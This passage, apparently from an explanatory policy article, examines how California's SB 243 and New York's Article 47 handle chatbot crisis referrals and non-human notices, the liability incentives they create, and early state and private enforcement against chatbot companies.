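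Three industry groups opposing SB 300 also argued that a company could be liable for a single failure, however good its safeguards were. The same concern applies to crisis referrals, because every classifier misses some users. If a company could owe $1,000 for each miss and nothing for false alarms, it has a reason to show the helpline after almost any sad remark. Teenagers might then learn to ignore it. New York's Article 47 requires only "reasonable efforts" at detection, which reduces this pressure but also makes it easier for a company to do very little.

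Fixed wording is a smaller problem for referrals than for non-human notices. Neither SB 243 nor Article 47 prescribes a script for referrals, so companies can adapt them to the user. Both also let a company choose which crisis service to mention, so it could give only a phone number, although more of Koko's users reported using a text line. Article 47's non-human notice must appear every three hours, even if a lonely user has just written about having no friends. Some researchers fear that a notice at that moment could do harm.

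A company can also comply fully while hardly anyone uses the helpline. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* describes SB 243's obligation as procedural, in that companies must put protocols in place and document them. ResourceBot met all of SB 243's requirements for a referral, yet in its follow-up surveys nobody reported using a service. California could learn much more from its annual reports if it also required companies to report how many users tapped a crisis link and what share of them were minors.

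### Enforcement so far

In July 2026, the industry groups opposing SB 300 wrote that SB 243 had not yet been "fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". The main government cases have relied on older laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Kentucky's attorney general also relied on consumer and privacy law.

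Private lawsuits have often instead accused companies of illegally intercepting chatbot conversations. JD Supra reports that such cases rose from two in 2021 to 30 in 2025. Neither these nor the consumer protection cases are likely to settle how many suicidal users a crisis protocol can legally miss.
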